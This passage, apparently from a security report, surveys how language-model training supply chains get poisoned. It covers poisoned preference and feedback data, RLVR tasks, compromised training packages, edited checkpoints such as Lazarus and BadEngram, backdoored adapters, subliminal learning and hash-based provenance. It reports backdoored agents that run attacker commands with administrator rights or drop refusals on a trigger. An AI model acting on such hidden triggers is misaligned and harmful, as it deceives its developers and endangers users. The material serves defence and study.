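*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a newer, less successful experiment, in which 10% of the pairs in a DPO run were poisoned to make the model express a negative view of AI whenever the subject came up. This worked on 30% of new prompts for a Pythia model and 7% for a Qwen model, even though both had learned to rate the attacker's answer above the alternative on nearly all the poisoned training pairs. Rating an answer more highly doesn't guarantee that a model will write one like it. Rando and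 Tramèr's attack lost much of its strength at a similar point.

The 0.5% and 10% figures don't contradict each other, because the attacks had different goals. The newer test also trained a small LoRA adapter for only one pass over the data, which may have limited the effect. But together, the results make poisoning preference data look less reliable than the earlier success with reward models suggested.

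### Poisoned ratings from users

Users have even less control than annotators, because they can write a prompt and rate the answer but can't choose the answer. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this limit. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs-up whenever the false one appears. GPT-5 produced the false statement in 43% of trials, so an attacker would need few attempts to get one to upvote.

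Hillel and colleagues simulated the attack rather than targeting a live service. They built a log of 2,000 rated answers and used it to train Zephyr, an open model with seven billion weights. In the log, 10% of the answers came from the simulated attacker and the rest came from an ordinary public dataset. The researchers measured the effect mostly with questions that offered one true and one false answer.

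When the false claim was about an invented animal, the model chose the false answer on 51% of questions, up from 5%. This rose to 65% when the attacker's prompts also included the question that other people would later ask. It was 97% when the researchers put the false claims directly into the training data instead of prompting the model to produce them.

The 51% is weak evidence of a new belief, because a model guessing between two options would choose the false one half the time. The training had removed the model's knowledge that the animal was invented without giving it much of a belief in the claim. The 65% is better evidence. But when Hillel and colleagues asked open questions, such as what the animal was, the model went back to its original answers in every mixture they tried with up to 5,000 examples. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them from the attacker, it gave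 the false answer 16% of the time.

The attack worked much better on code. The researchers upvoted programs that don't check whether they have connected to the genuine server, which leaves the connection open to interception. After training on the same mixture of 2,000 examples, the model made this mistake in 60% of its answers to open programming requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that a model can already write the program both safely and unsafely, so the ratings only have to make one way more common, whereas teaching it a new fact means overcoming what it learned in pre-training. This result is more worrying for the company with the coding assistant, because the model can give unsafe code to many users without anyone asking a suspicious question.

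The test with false financial news supports the finding that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the data. Before the attack, Zephyr chose the false headline 34% of the time. The effect became statistically significant with 100 malicious ratings, and the rate was still 73% when those ratings were mixed with 10,000 ordinary examples.

However, the attack seems to depend heavily on how a developer uses the ratings. The main results come from a method that learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When Hillel and colleagues repeated the invented-animal test with DPO, the false claim appeared in 11% of the two-choice answers and 5% of the open ones. They call the two methods comparable, but 11% is far below 51% or 65%.

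Training on user feedback assumes that a thumbs-up means a user liked something the model would have said anyway, and this attack breaks that assumption. A developer could ignore ratings on conversations where the prompt supplied the answer, and limit how much any account, or any group of very similar prompts, can contribute. Two hundred requests to choose between the same pair of sentences would be fairly easy to spot, though an attacker could vary the wording. Hillel and colleagues could not test whether commercial services have such safeguards.

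### Poisoned practice tasks

Models also learn from tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems or functions that must pass a set of tests. In this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes several attempts at each task, and training reinforces the correct ones. Somebody has to write the tasks, so an attacker may be able to poison the training through them, even though no annotator judges the answers and the program rewards only correct ones.

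In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added 200 poisoned tasks to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 tasks. Each poisoned task combined a genuine problem with a harmful request in such a way that a model that refused the request would also earn no reward for the problem. The checking program was unchanged and worked correctly, so a developer who audited only that program would find nothing wrong.

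The researchers tested five models with 3 to 14 billion weights on sets of mathematics, science and programming tasks. On average across the results they list, the models gave harmful answers to 14% of triggered requests before training and 69% afterwards. In their summary, they report a 73% fall in safety, which seems to be a different measure. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were about as safe and as good at the work as models trained on clean tasks.

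Guo and colleagues chose the 200 tasks by testing candidates on Llama 3 models, and the model that changed most was also a Llama 3 model. The tasks still worked well on the other model families, where the rate of harmful answers rose by at least 42 percentage points, so an attacker would not need a copy of the developer's model.

The harmful request is visible in the text of these tasks, so a reviewer who read one would probably reject it, and an ordinary content filter might too. The experiment is most relevant to a developer who buys tasks in bulk and tests only whether the answers are correct. Guo and colleagues didn't try to teach a less obvious bad behaviour, such as careless error handling, which might be harder for a reader to spot.

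A vendor may also supply the whole environment in which a model trains. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026), researchers used a simulator to implant a backdoor in the control system of a robot trained in it, without seeing or altering the robot's rewards. The simulated computers and websites that language-model agents practise on could have the same weakness, but this is a guess, because the study tested only simpler agents.

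### From a security scanner to a data vendor

In spring 2026, a chain of attacks on software reached Mercor, one of the companies that produce this kind of data. It began with Trivy, a widely used software security scanner. Halting Problems' *LiteLLM Python SDK PyPI Hijacking & Cascading Trust Failure* dates the compromise of Trivy to 19 March, but this date is uncertain because the same source gives the wrong hour for the next step. The attack had certainly begun by 23 March, when a message quoted in Coopersmith's *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* (2026) described it as still growing.

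LiteLLM, the package that connects applications to model providers, used Trivy in its automated code checks, and its developers believe the attackers got in through Trivy. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), a group known as TeamPCP obtained a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials through Trivy and used them to publish two malicious versions of the package.

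LiteLLM was compromised on 24 March. *Security Townhall Updates*, by Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, puts the first malicious version at 10:39 UTC that day, and an independent malware record, OSV's *MAL 2026 2144* (2026), appeared 36 minutes later. The Next Web and a lawsuit against Mercor give the date as 27 March, possibly because the compromise of Telnyx, another package in the same campaign, became public that day.

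PyPI, the public index of Python packages, blocked the two malicious versions of LiteLLM after about 40 minutes. The Next Web puts LiteLLM's downloads at 97 million a month, which is about 90,000 in 40 minutes at an even rate, though many of those would have been of older, safe versions. The malicious code collected passwords and access keys. In one of the two versions, it ran whenever Python started, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), customers who used its official container image were safe because that image pins the versions of its components.

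On 31 March, Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. It told Nolan that it had moved quickly to contain the breach and that outside investigators were examining it. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) calls this the first official confirmation by a victim of the campaign.

Most of the details come from Lapsus$, an extortion group that claimed to have taken about four terabytes from Mercor, including 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The Next Web presents the total as Mercor's own finding but attributes the breakdown to court filings and the hackers' claims. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the hackers' claims. Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include internal messages and recordings of contractors talking to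 Mercor's AI systems. Hartman says the group reportedly got in with a stolen credential for Mercor's private network. It is unclear how Lapsus$ got anything TeamPCP had stolen, though security researchers believe the two groups were working together.

Meta then paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to a Wired report cited by The Next Web. OpenAI said it was investigating but kept its projects going. Mercor's customers mainly worried that the thieves had learned how the companies select data, instruct annotators and train their models. Nolan describes unconfirmed reports that some customers' datasets had also leaked.

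### What it would take to alter the data

The reported harm was theft, and nobody has reported any change to the data that Mercor supplies. Read access is enough to steal finished examples. The attackers would also have needed write access to poison them, through a credential that let them save files where Mercor keeps its data, control the software its contractors use, or act as a contractor.

Hartman reports that TeamPCP checked which stolen cloud credentials still worked and, within a day, began listing its victims' servers, databases and storage. A vendor might well keep datasets in such storage, so the attackers may have come close to the training data. But Hartman is describing the group's behaviour across its victims, and there is no public evidence of what it could write to at Mercor.

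The attackers would also have to change the data before a customer downloaded it, because a later change to Mercor's copy would affect that customer only if it downloaded the data again. If they altered the examples before delivery, the customer would have no earlier version to compare them with, and checking even a perfect delivery record would confirm only that the altered version arrived intact. Mercor could still catch the change by comparing the delivered files with its contractors' original submissions, if it kept those where the attackers could not reach them.

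The altered examples would then have to pass the customer's checks and be numerous enough to have an effect. The theft could help attackers pass those checks, because instructions to annotators describe what a good example looks like and selection criteria show what the customer rejects. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their filters secret for this reason. If Lapsus$ did take identity documents, someone could also try to use them to join a vendor's workforce as a qualified expert and deliver poisoned work in the normal way. That would take longer than editing files, but it wouldn't depend on a stolen credential that Mercor might cancel.

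An attacker who compromises a vendor with several large customers could also reach all of them at once. Banerjee and Aarne recommend extra scrutiny of externally sourced data, and records that would let a vendor prove who had handled it, but they say working methods for this still need research.

### Training packages that leave the dataset alone

The malicious LiteLLM release could endanger training data without modifying it directly. If a package steals the key to a company's storage, the attacker can use that key to edit the training data days later. By then the company may have removed the package and believe the problem is over. The company therefore has to replace every credential the package could have read, as well as remove the malicious version.

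A similar theft had reached training software in December 2022, through PyTorch, which many researchers use to train models. PyTorch's nightly build, a daily test version, relied on a component that the project kept on its own index. An attacker put a malicious package with the same name on PyPI, and the standard installer downloaded it instead of the real component. From 25 to 30 December, people who used that installer to get the nightly build on Linux could receive the malicious package, which collected system information and private files, including access keys, and sent them out. PyTorch's maintainers renamed the component and said that the stable releases were unaffected. As with LiteLLM, the known harm was theft, but PyTorch's victims were more likely to be people who train models.

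A compromised package can also interfere with the training itself. Software loads the samples, feeds them to the model and updates the weights, and malicious code at any of these steps can make the model learn something that isn't in the dataset.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, demonstrated this with the program files that come with some downloaded models. These files define how the model works, and the developer's computer runs them during training. Nearly half of the top 60 text-generation models on Hugging Face needed such custom code.

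The researchers altered such code to recognise passwords, access keys and similar secrets in a company's private fine-tuning data, turn them into extra training samples and train the model on them during the run. The company's dataset and training script didn't change, and the extra samples were not counted in the loss, the error figure engineers watch to see whether training is going well. After the company put the model online, the attacker could retrieve the secrets with particular queries. In the default set-up, which trained a LoRA adapter on a Llama model with three billion weights, the attack recovered more than 98% of the secrets exactly.

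The attack doesn't need an internet connection during training, because the secrets leave inside the model. Many companies fine-tune on their own isolated machines to keep data private, but isolation alone would not stop this attack.

Li and colleagues used extra samples to teach the model to repeat secrets so that they could steal data. An attacker could presumably use the same method to teach it something else, such as recommending an unsafe function. This would be data poisoning, but the poisoned samples would exist only during training, so an investigator who searched the dataset afterwards wouldn't find them. Li and colleagues didn't test this, and a more complex behaviour might need more samples, or more varied ones, than the code could produce unnoticed.

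A developer has to check the training code as carefully as the data. The safest option is a model that standard software can run without custom files. If that isn't possible, the developer can pin the custom files to one version and have someone read them. Reading them may not be enough, since Li and colleagues report that their code evaded the audits they tried.

### Whether anyone would notice

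Few people seem to read the training code they reuse. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (Kim, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called GradLock, which hides in a training toolkit and stores private training images in the model's weights. Anyone who later obtains the weights can extract the images. With the default settings, the weights had room for about 146 images, and the model's accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. GradLock isn't poisoning in the usual sense, because it is designed to steal data rather than change how a model behaves, but it shows how malicious code might get into a training run.

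The researchers gave the toolkit to 30 final-year software students for a course project. The students had to train a model to recognise a particular person's face, and their grades depended mainly on how well it worked. The malicious code was in a file of helper functions, in a routine that looked like ordinary model preparation.

Of the 30 students, five tried to inspect the code and one identified the malicious part. The study's headline figure is that 28 students (93.3%) failed to detect it, but if only one student found it, 29 (96.7%) missed it. The study also gives 93.3% as the share who ran the code without examining it, which conflicts with the five who tried to inspect it, and an appendix gives it as the share who submitted the trained model. The count of one in 30 is the clearest result and supports the study's point at least as strongly as the headline figure.

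The students knew how to program, but they had little experience with deep learning, and their grades didn't reward checking for security problems. An engineering team that reviews every outside package might do better, while a small company in a hurry to fine-tune a model may be more like the students. The student who did find the code was suspicious and found it with an AI code-review tool rather than by reading. One case can't establish how well such tools work, but a developer could easily test them by planting a harmless imitation of GradLock in its own training code and checking whether the tool reports it.

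## Inherited models: downloaded weights, adapters and model-written data

A company can check its training data and code and still end up with a backdoor if the model it started from already had one. *BadNets* (2017), by Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg, described this risk and is the usual starting point for research on backdoors in neural networks. Training an image classifier could take weeks on expensive hardware, so many people outsourced the job or downloaded a finished network and adapted it. Gu and colleagues trained a network to recognise American road signs, but to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign whenever it carried a particular sticker. The network classified ordinary signs about as accurately as a clean one, so a buyer who tested it on their own pictures would have had no reason to reject it.

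The researchers then retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, as a buyer might. The sticker still reduced accuracy by 25% on average, though it no longer caused the exact mistake the attacker had planned, because the Swedish network had a different set of possible answers.

### How a model's history gets lost

Language models can have much longer histories. Suppose the company with the coding assistant wants a small model that runs cheaply. A laboratory trained the base model, and a university group fine-tuned it on code. A hobbyist merged that version with a mathematics model descended from the same base, by combining their weights. Someone else trained an adapter for the merged model, added it to the weights and compressed the result by storing each weight less precisely.

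In simplified form, the weights the company downloads are

W = R(W₀ + aΔ₁ + bΔ₂ + BA)

W₀ is the base model, Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes made by the code and mathematics fine-tunes, and a and b are the proportions in which the hobbyist mixed them. BA is the adapter, the product of two thin matrices, and R is the rounding. A backdoor can enter through any of these terms. A backdoor in the base model stays at full strength unless a later change happens to cancel it, while the merge scales down a backdoor in Δ₁. Scaling can weaken a backdoor, but *BadMerging* (2024) presented an attack on image classifiers that was designed to survive scaling and required the attacker to supply only one of the merged models.

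Publishers typically record something at each step, but rarely enough to repeat it.

| Step | Usually recorded | Usually lost |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Developer, size, licence, broad description of the data | The data itself and what the filters removed |
| Fine-tune | Name of the base model, sometimes the dataset | Exact versions of both |
| Merge | Names of the parent models, often the proportions | Which parent a behaviour came from |
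| Adapter | Name of the base model, adapter size | The training examples |
| Compressed copy | Name of the original, number format | Exact version of the original, any text used to tune the compression |

On Hugging Face, a publisher can name a model's parent and say whether the new model is a fine-tune, a merge, an adapter or a compressed copy. The accuracy of these entries depends on the publisher's honesty and care, and a parent's name without a commit identifier doesn't show which version the publisher used.

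Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million Hugging Face models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, using family trees that connect models to their parents. They found that descriptions became shorter from parent to child and relied more on templates and automatically generated text. Licences drifted from restrictive terms to permissive ones, often in breach of the parent's licence. A parent's licence is public and easy to copy, so publishers who get it wrong probably don't keep better records of their training data. The trees rely on publishers to declare a model's parent, so the worst-documented models may be missing from them.

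A buyer can't reconstruct the missing history from the weights, because, as Banerjee notes, poisoned examples may leave no obvious trace there.

Testing the original model doesn't show that a compressed copy is safe. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Egashira, Staab and colleagues built models that behaved normally at full precision but misbehaved once compressed into GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers. In their test with insecure code, the two versions differed by 88.7 percentage points. The person who compresses such a model may be honest and may even have tested the original first, so a company has to test the compressed copy it will run.

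### Poisoned checkpoints for coding agents

A coding agent makes an inherited backdoor more dangerous because it can run commands as well as write text. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which Microsoft published on 12 November, describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on someone else's machine. A company that fine-tuned on a poisoned dataset can at least search that dataset afterwards, but one that downloaded a poisoned checkpoint may have no dataset to search.

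Two days earlier, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) described a way to put a backdoor into a checkpoint without poisoning any data. The method, Lazarus, edits fewer than ten neurons in most of the reported tests. Neurons are small units inside the model that become active on some inputs, and the researchers chose ones that are almost never active. A company that trains the edited checkpoint further is using a poisoned input, just as it would be after a model swap. Lazarus is not a training-time attack on the edited model itself, because it doesn't go through that model's training data.

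*Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a backdoor tested on three open-weight models. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, the researchers edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last feed-forward layer, using 23 example sessions to adjust them. The edited model produced the attacker's command at least 98.8% of the time when the trigger was present, and never in the sessions they checked without it. On Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-IT, the success rate ranged from 51% to 99.5%, depending on the setup.

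Most of those rates come from scoring the model on recorded sessions, using a short, harmless command that prints a marker. When Nemotron generated text freely, it produced the command in about 99% of triggered sessions. In one setup, it also did so in 0.14% of sessions without the trigger, or about one in 700. A busy company might notice these stray commands, but someone running a short evaluation probably wouldn't. The rates measure whether the model writes the command, and in a full attack the agent would also need permission to run it.

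In one demonstration, researchers asked a version of Nemotron with ten edited neurons to repair a web server. The model worked normally for three turns. When the server then returned a connection error, the model produced a command that downloaded a script and ran it with full administrator rights inside the test container. The command could be short because the attacker could make the downloaded script as long as they liked.

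Ordinary tests showed little damage. The edited Qwen models kept most of their scores on a mathematics test, and their pass rate on Terminal-Bench, a test of agent tasks, fell from 46.59% to 42.05%. Those percentages match 41 and 37 passes out of 88 tasks, and a difference of four tasks could easily be chance. Testers could also miss the trigger, which Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports can be as ordinary as a change of date. A test run in 2026 would not set off a backdoor that activates in 2027 unless the evaluator changed the clock.

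Lazarus shows that an attacker who can edit a model's weights doesn't need hundreds of poisoned samples and doesn't have to get anything past a crawler, filter or sampling step. Microsoft has seen no attacker use the technique, which requires access that most people don't have. But an insider or someone with a stolen account could have that access, and anyone can publish an edited copy of an open model under a new name.

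A buyer who has the original weights can compare them with the download. Microsoft advises doing this before deployment and after every update, according to Help Net Security. Legitimate fine-tuning makes small changes across many weights, while an implant of this kind tends to make large changes to a few groups of them. If the record of a model's parent is lost, a buyer may compare a fine-tune with the wrong version of its base and find differences everywhere. Merging or compressing a model also changes nearly every weight, even without an attack.

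Microsoft also recommends asking advanced AI agents to look for suspicious edits. Its researchers found that such agents could spot them, although Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who worked on Lazarus, acknowledges that no scan can prove a model safe. Kevin Kirkwood, Exabeam's security chief, points out in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft's article includes no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. He adds that finding experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would catch an attacker who had planned to evade it. AI agents may also help attackers, since Microsoft credits one, Claude Code running Opus 4.5, with discovering most of the threat without human guidance.

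### A backdoor in the model's memory tables

A comparison has to cover every part of the model, and some recent models have parts that older checking methods might leave out. DeepSeek's Engram design and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next add large tables of learned values. Short runs of tokens in the input determine which rows the model looks up, and a gate controls how strongly those rows affect the rest of the computation. The tables can sit in cheaper storage than the main weights, known as the backbone. Leaving out a smoothing step, the model updates its internal state h like this:

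h′ = h + αv

Here v is what the model retrieved from the table, after some processing, and α is the gate, a number between 0 and 1.

*BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can put a backdoor in this part of the model without changing the backbone. The attack was first tested on a model of only 14.2 million weights, which learned to choose among five tools. After the attack, the model chose the attacker's tool 96.6% of the time when the trigger was present and 0.1% of the time on matching inputs without it. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs was 99.6%.

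Fogel and colleagues used the small model to locate the backdoor. With the trigger still in the input, they replaced the retrieved values with those from the clean model, and the success rate fell to 0.15%. Closing the gate by setting α to zero reduced it to 0.32%. When they copied the attacked memory's outputs into a clean model, the success rate returned to 96.6%. These tests showed that the backdoor worked only through the memory in this model. Further tests showed that v caused most of the harmful behaviour and that the altered gates contributed little by themselves.

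They then attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 176 billion weights, to make it answer harmful requests. They changed 32.8 million weights, or 0.019% of the total, all in the components that process and gate the retrieved values. They didn't change the table, so a check of the table and the backbone would have missed the attack. On 115 requests from the HarmBench test set, the model gave harmful answers 47.8% of the time with the trigger and 0.9% without it. On 50 requests from AdvBench, a separately attacked copy gave harmful answers 64.0% of the time with the trigger and 0.0% without it. The clean model gave harmful answers at most 3.5% of the time in these two tests, even with the trigger.

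The attack also worked on other requests and with another trigger. The AdvBench copy reached 45.0% on HarmBench without further training, and a different trigger reached 67.0%. The team also attached an Engram memory to an older DeepSeek model and trained only the memory. The trigger raised that model's rate of harmful answers from 23.9% to 79.5%. This is weaker evidence, because a model that answers almost a quarter of harmful requests without a trigger would attract attention.

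The evidence about normal performance is thin. The attacked Qwen model answered 84 of 100 simple factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the clean one. That difference could be chance, and the questions don't measure whether the model became worse at programming. In the main tests, the requests were also already wrapped in text meant to get round the model's rules, which helped the trigger work. A backdoor that switches off refusals mainly benefits someone who can type the trigger. Unlike the Lazarus demonstration, it wouldn't by itself run commands on a customer's computer.

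How a publisher packages the memory affects who could carry out the attack. Qwen stores it in the same checkpoint files as the backbone, so any change to the memory alters those files. If a publisher distributed the memory separately, as Engram's design allows, an attacker could replace it without changing any backbone file.

### Adapters

Adapters are also separate parts of a model, and there are far more of them. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that users have uploaded hundreds of thousands to Hugging Face. People download them, add them to a base model and deploy the result, often after only a quick test. The paper also reports that poisoned training data can reliably put a backdoor in an adapter. An adapter takes little compute to train and is small enough to share easily. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a LoRA adapter of rank 16 (a common size)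 needs about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

An attacker can add a backdoor to an adapter that someone else trained. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an attack called CBA that does this without access to the data the adapter's creator used. The attack had a high success rate on six publicly available adapters. An attacker could alter a popular adapter and publish it as an improved version, and it would still do the job that made the original popular.

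An adapter file contains only the changes to the base model, so a buyer can inspect them without finding the original. This should make an adapter easier to inspect than a full checkpoint, but there is no neutral version of the changes to compare them with. Large changes to a few parts of the model don't prove that an adapter is poisoned, because a good adapter for writing database queries may make them too.

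Researchers have tried to detect backdoored adapters from their weights alone, with mixed results. According to the survey, PEFTGuard, a detector that examines an adapter's weights, caught none of the adapters poisoned with CBA. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) studies a defender who has only the weights and no training data or trigger, which is realistic for someone downloading an adapter. But the paper assumes, unless it says otherwise, that the attacker doesn't try to evade the detector, and the PEFTGuard result shows how much detection can depend on that assumption.

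CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) proposes a two-stage approach to finding backdoored LoRA models before anyone deploys them. This makes sense for a repository this large because a quick scan can select suspicious adapters for a slower test. However, if the scan wrongly flagged 1% of 300,000 clean adapters, 3,000 false alarms would still need the slower test, and any poisoned adapter that the scan missed would never reach it.

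Once someone merges an adapter into the base model's weights and publishes only the combined model, users no longer have a small, separate file to scan. Unless the publisher mentions the adapter, they won't know it was used.

### When fine-tuning removes an inherited backdoor

Most companies train a downloaded model further on their own data. Whether this removes a backdoor depends largely on whether their examples involve the planted behaviour. Training adjusts each weight according to how much it contributed to the model's errors on the training examples. If a neuron has activity x and outgoing weight u, it contributes xu to the next step, and the adjustment to u is proportional to x. If the neuron is inactive on every example the company uses, x is zero and ordinary training leaves u unchanged.

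Many developers also shrink all weights slightly at each step, but this has little effect here. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a shrinkage setting of 0.1, both ordinary values, each step multiplies the weight by 0.999999, so after 10,000 steps it still has 99% of its original size. This is a simplified case. In practice, rarely active neurons can still be slightly active when the trigger is absent, and training changes other parts of the model that feed into them. The trigger could stop working as a result, but the company can't count on that.

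Fine-tuning through a new adapter gives even less reason for confidence, because it leaves all the inherited weights unchanged. The adapter would have to learn to counteract a behaviour that never appears in its training examples. *BadNets* set up a similar situation by retraining only the later layers for Swedish signs.

The experiments on language models fit this account fairly well. Clean post-training left the triggered backdoor in Hu and colleagues' study almost intact, but removed most of the untriggered company preference in Graf and colleagues' study.

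The main evidence that fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor comes from Souly and colleagues. Their backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, and it almost disappeared after fine-tuning on clean examples. The clean examples may have worked because they taught the model when to refuse, which is the behaviour the backdoor switched off. A company that fine-tunes only on database queries shouldn't expect the same result.

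The older work on sleeper agents suggests the opposite, and Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) still cites it as evidence that a range of safety training methods can fail to remove a backdoor. The sleeper agents work is more relevant here than to web poisoning, because a dishonest publisher can do the same extensive malicious fine-tuning before releasing a checkpoint.

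Fine-tuning can also activate a backdoor in an inherited model. In *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs* (2025), Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues created models that behaved well when downloaded but, after fine-tuning on ordinary data, inserted advertisements, refused harmless requests or became easier to jailbreak. The attack didn't depend on a particular dataset or training setup. Because the buyer's own training acts as the trigger, testing the downloaded checkpoint would reveal nothing wrong. The buyer might also blame their own data, since the model behaved well until they trained it.

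A company can protect against this kind of model by repeating its safety tests after fine-tuning, which it should do anyway. Repeating the tests won't detect a triggered backdoor that stays inactive both times. The Lazarus and BadEngram results come from the altered models as an attacker would distribute them, so they don't show how much of either backdoor would remain after a buyer trained the model further. The argument about inactive neurons suggests that Lazarus might last well. The BadEngram attack on Qwen may be less likely to last, because it changed components that also process ordinary text, and training on such text would adjust them.

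### Training data written by another model

A company's model can also inherit behaviour from a model whose weights the company never downloads. Developers commonly have a large model write example answers, solve practice tasks or rewrite web pages, then train a smaller model on the results. The model that produces the data is usually called the teacher and the one trained on it the student, and the two can be the same size. The company may read and filter the examples and check the answers, much as it would with a data vendor's work.

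*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) shows a problem with relying on those checks. The researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano to favour owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that wasn't just numbers in the expected format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, none of which mentioned owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the fine-tuned copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

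Harmful traits could also pass from teacher to student. The team used a teacher that had learned to give harmful advice after fine-tuning on insecure code, and again asked it only for numbers. They removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful replies to some ordinary questions, which models trained on numbers from normal teachers almost never did. Code and worked solutions to math problems could carry traits in the same way.

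A student reliably picked up the trait only when it shared a base model with the teacher. Numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano did not pass the preference to a Qwen model, for example. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass traits to each other, but they reportedly started from the same weights. A model that was shown the numbers in its prompt, but not trained on them, couldn't identify the trait. A reviewer who asks a model to read the dataset and look for hidden preferences might therefore find nothing.

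A short calculation shows why the base model matters. Let the student's weights be w and the teacher's be w + d, where d is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any set of inputs, their outputs differ by about Jd, where J is a matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small training step of size η to match the teacher's outputs, its weights move by ηJᵀJd. The part of that movement in the direction of d is proportional to

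dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²

This product can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, gets no closer. This holds whether the inputs concern owls or numbers. With a different base model, the student's J would differ from the teacher's, and the product could have either sign. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version of this result, but it also covers only a small step in which the student matches the teacher's outputs directly. It helps explain why the effect depends on a shared base model, but it doesn't predict how strong the effect will be after thousands of steps on sampled text.

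These experiments don't demonstrate a supply-chain attack. The teacher model generated all of the fine-tuning data, whereas most of the attackers described so far control only a small share. The traits were also general tendencies with no trigger to hide them, so a company that tested for a preference for owls would have found it easily. To use the method against a closed model, an attacker would need a teacher built on the same base model, which outsiders normally can't get, except perhaps through the developer's fine-tuning service.

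The shared-base condition is much easier to meet for open models. Anyone can download a popular base model, give it an unwanted trait and publish a dataset of its useful, correct answers. Many people who download that dataset will be training models from the same family. The condition may not reliably protect people training other models either. Phantom Transfer, the attack that Banerjee and Aarne cite for its resistance to filtering, adapts subliminal learning to otherwise ordinary datasets, and its developers report that it works across different models.

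Checking answers for accuracy doesn't address this, because they can all be correct. A company can reduce the risk by using a teacher from a different model family, or by limiting how much of its data comes from any one model. It also needs to record which model and version generated each example. If a teacher later turns out to be poisoned, the company can find that model's examples and retrain without them. Many datasets keep only the finished text, and a student's published history may list the dataset but not the model that generated it.

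## Provenance controls: what hashes, signatures and records can prove

Provenance controls, such as a record of which model wrote each training example, give evidence about a file's history, including whether it has changed and who approved it. They don't test what the file would teach a model.

Suppose a curator collects a million programming questions and answers from public web pages and publishes them as a dataset. The company with the coding assistant downloads the dataset, cleans it and trains on it. Five controls could protect the data along the way.

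| Control | What a successful check proves | Who can check | Access it closes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash at collection | The page is the same as when the curator hashed it | Anyone with the curator's list of hashes | Changing a page, or buying its domain, after collection |
| Signed release | The holder of a particular key approved exactly these files | Anyone who knows which key is the curator's | Altering the dataset on a repository, or taking over the curator's account name |
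| Transformation record | A named program turned one version of the data into the next | The company and its auditors | Editing the data between or during cleaning steps |
| Signed checkpoint | The signer approved exactly these weights | The team that trains the model further, or a customer | Swapping the weights in storage |
| Bill of materials | Only what the supplier claims went into the model | Customers and investigators | None by itself |

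### Hashing the data at collection

The curator computes a hash h = H(x) of each page's content x and publishes it beside the page's address. A developer who later downloads x′ from that address computes H(x′) and discards the page if the result differs from h. Nobody knows how to make a different file that matches a given hash from a modern function such as SHA-256, so the check defeats an attacker who buys an expired domain and changes the pages it serves.

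A hash can reveal changes only to the data it covers. Carlini and colleagues found that one release of LAION-5B included hashes of each image's web address and caption but not of the image itself, so the hashes would still have matched if an attacker had replaced the image.

Users also have to check the hashes. Two older collections of celebrity photographs, FaceScrub and PubFig, came with proper hashes but no official download program. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular unofficial download scripts for each dataset. Only one script per dataset could verify the hashes, and PubFig's users had to run that check as a separate step.

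A hash protects only against changes made after someone computed it. LAION-400M now has hashes of its images, but nobody seems to have kept the original files, so whoever computed the hashes presumably used a later download. If an attacker had replaced an image before that download, its hash would match the replacement.

### What strict hashing would cost

About 183 million of LAION-400M's 408 million images had changed by August 2022, though none of the changed domains that Carlini and colleagues sampled looked malicious. A developer who rejected every changed image would lose about 45% of the dataset. If an attacker had replaced 1,000 images, as in the team's wrong-label tests, the developer would discard about 183,000 harmless images for each poisoned one.

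The real loss would probably be higher than 45%. The team didn't have the original files, so it couldn't compare hashes. Instead, it used a CLIP model to summarise the old and new pictures as lists of numbers, and counted a picture as changed if the similarity between the lists fell below 0.99. A photograph that a website had saved again at slightly lower quality could pass this test but fail a hash check.

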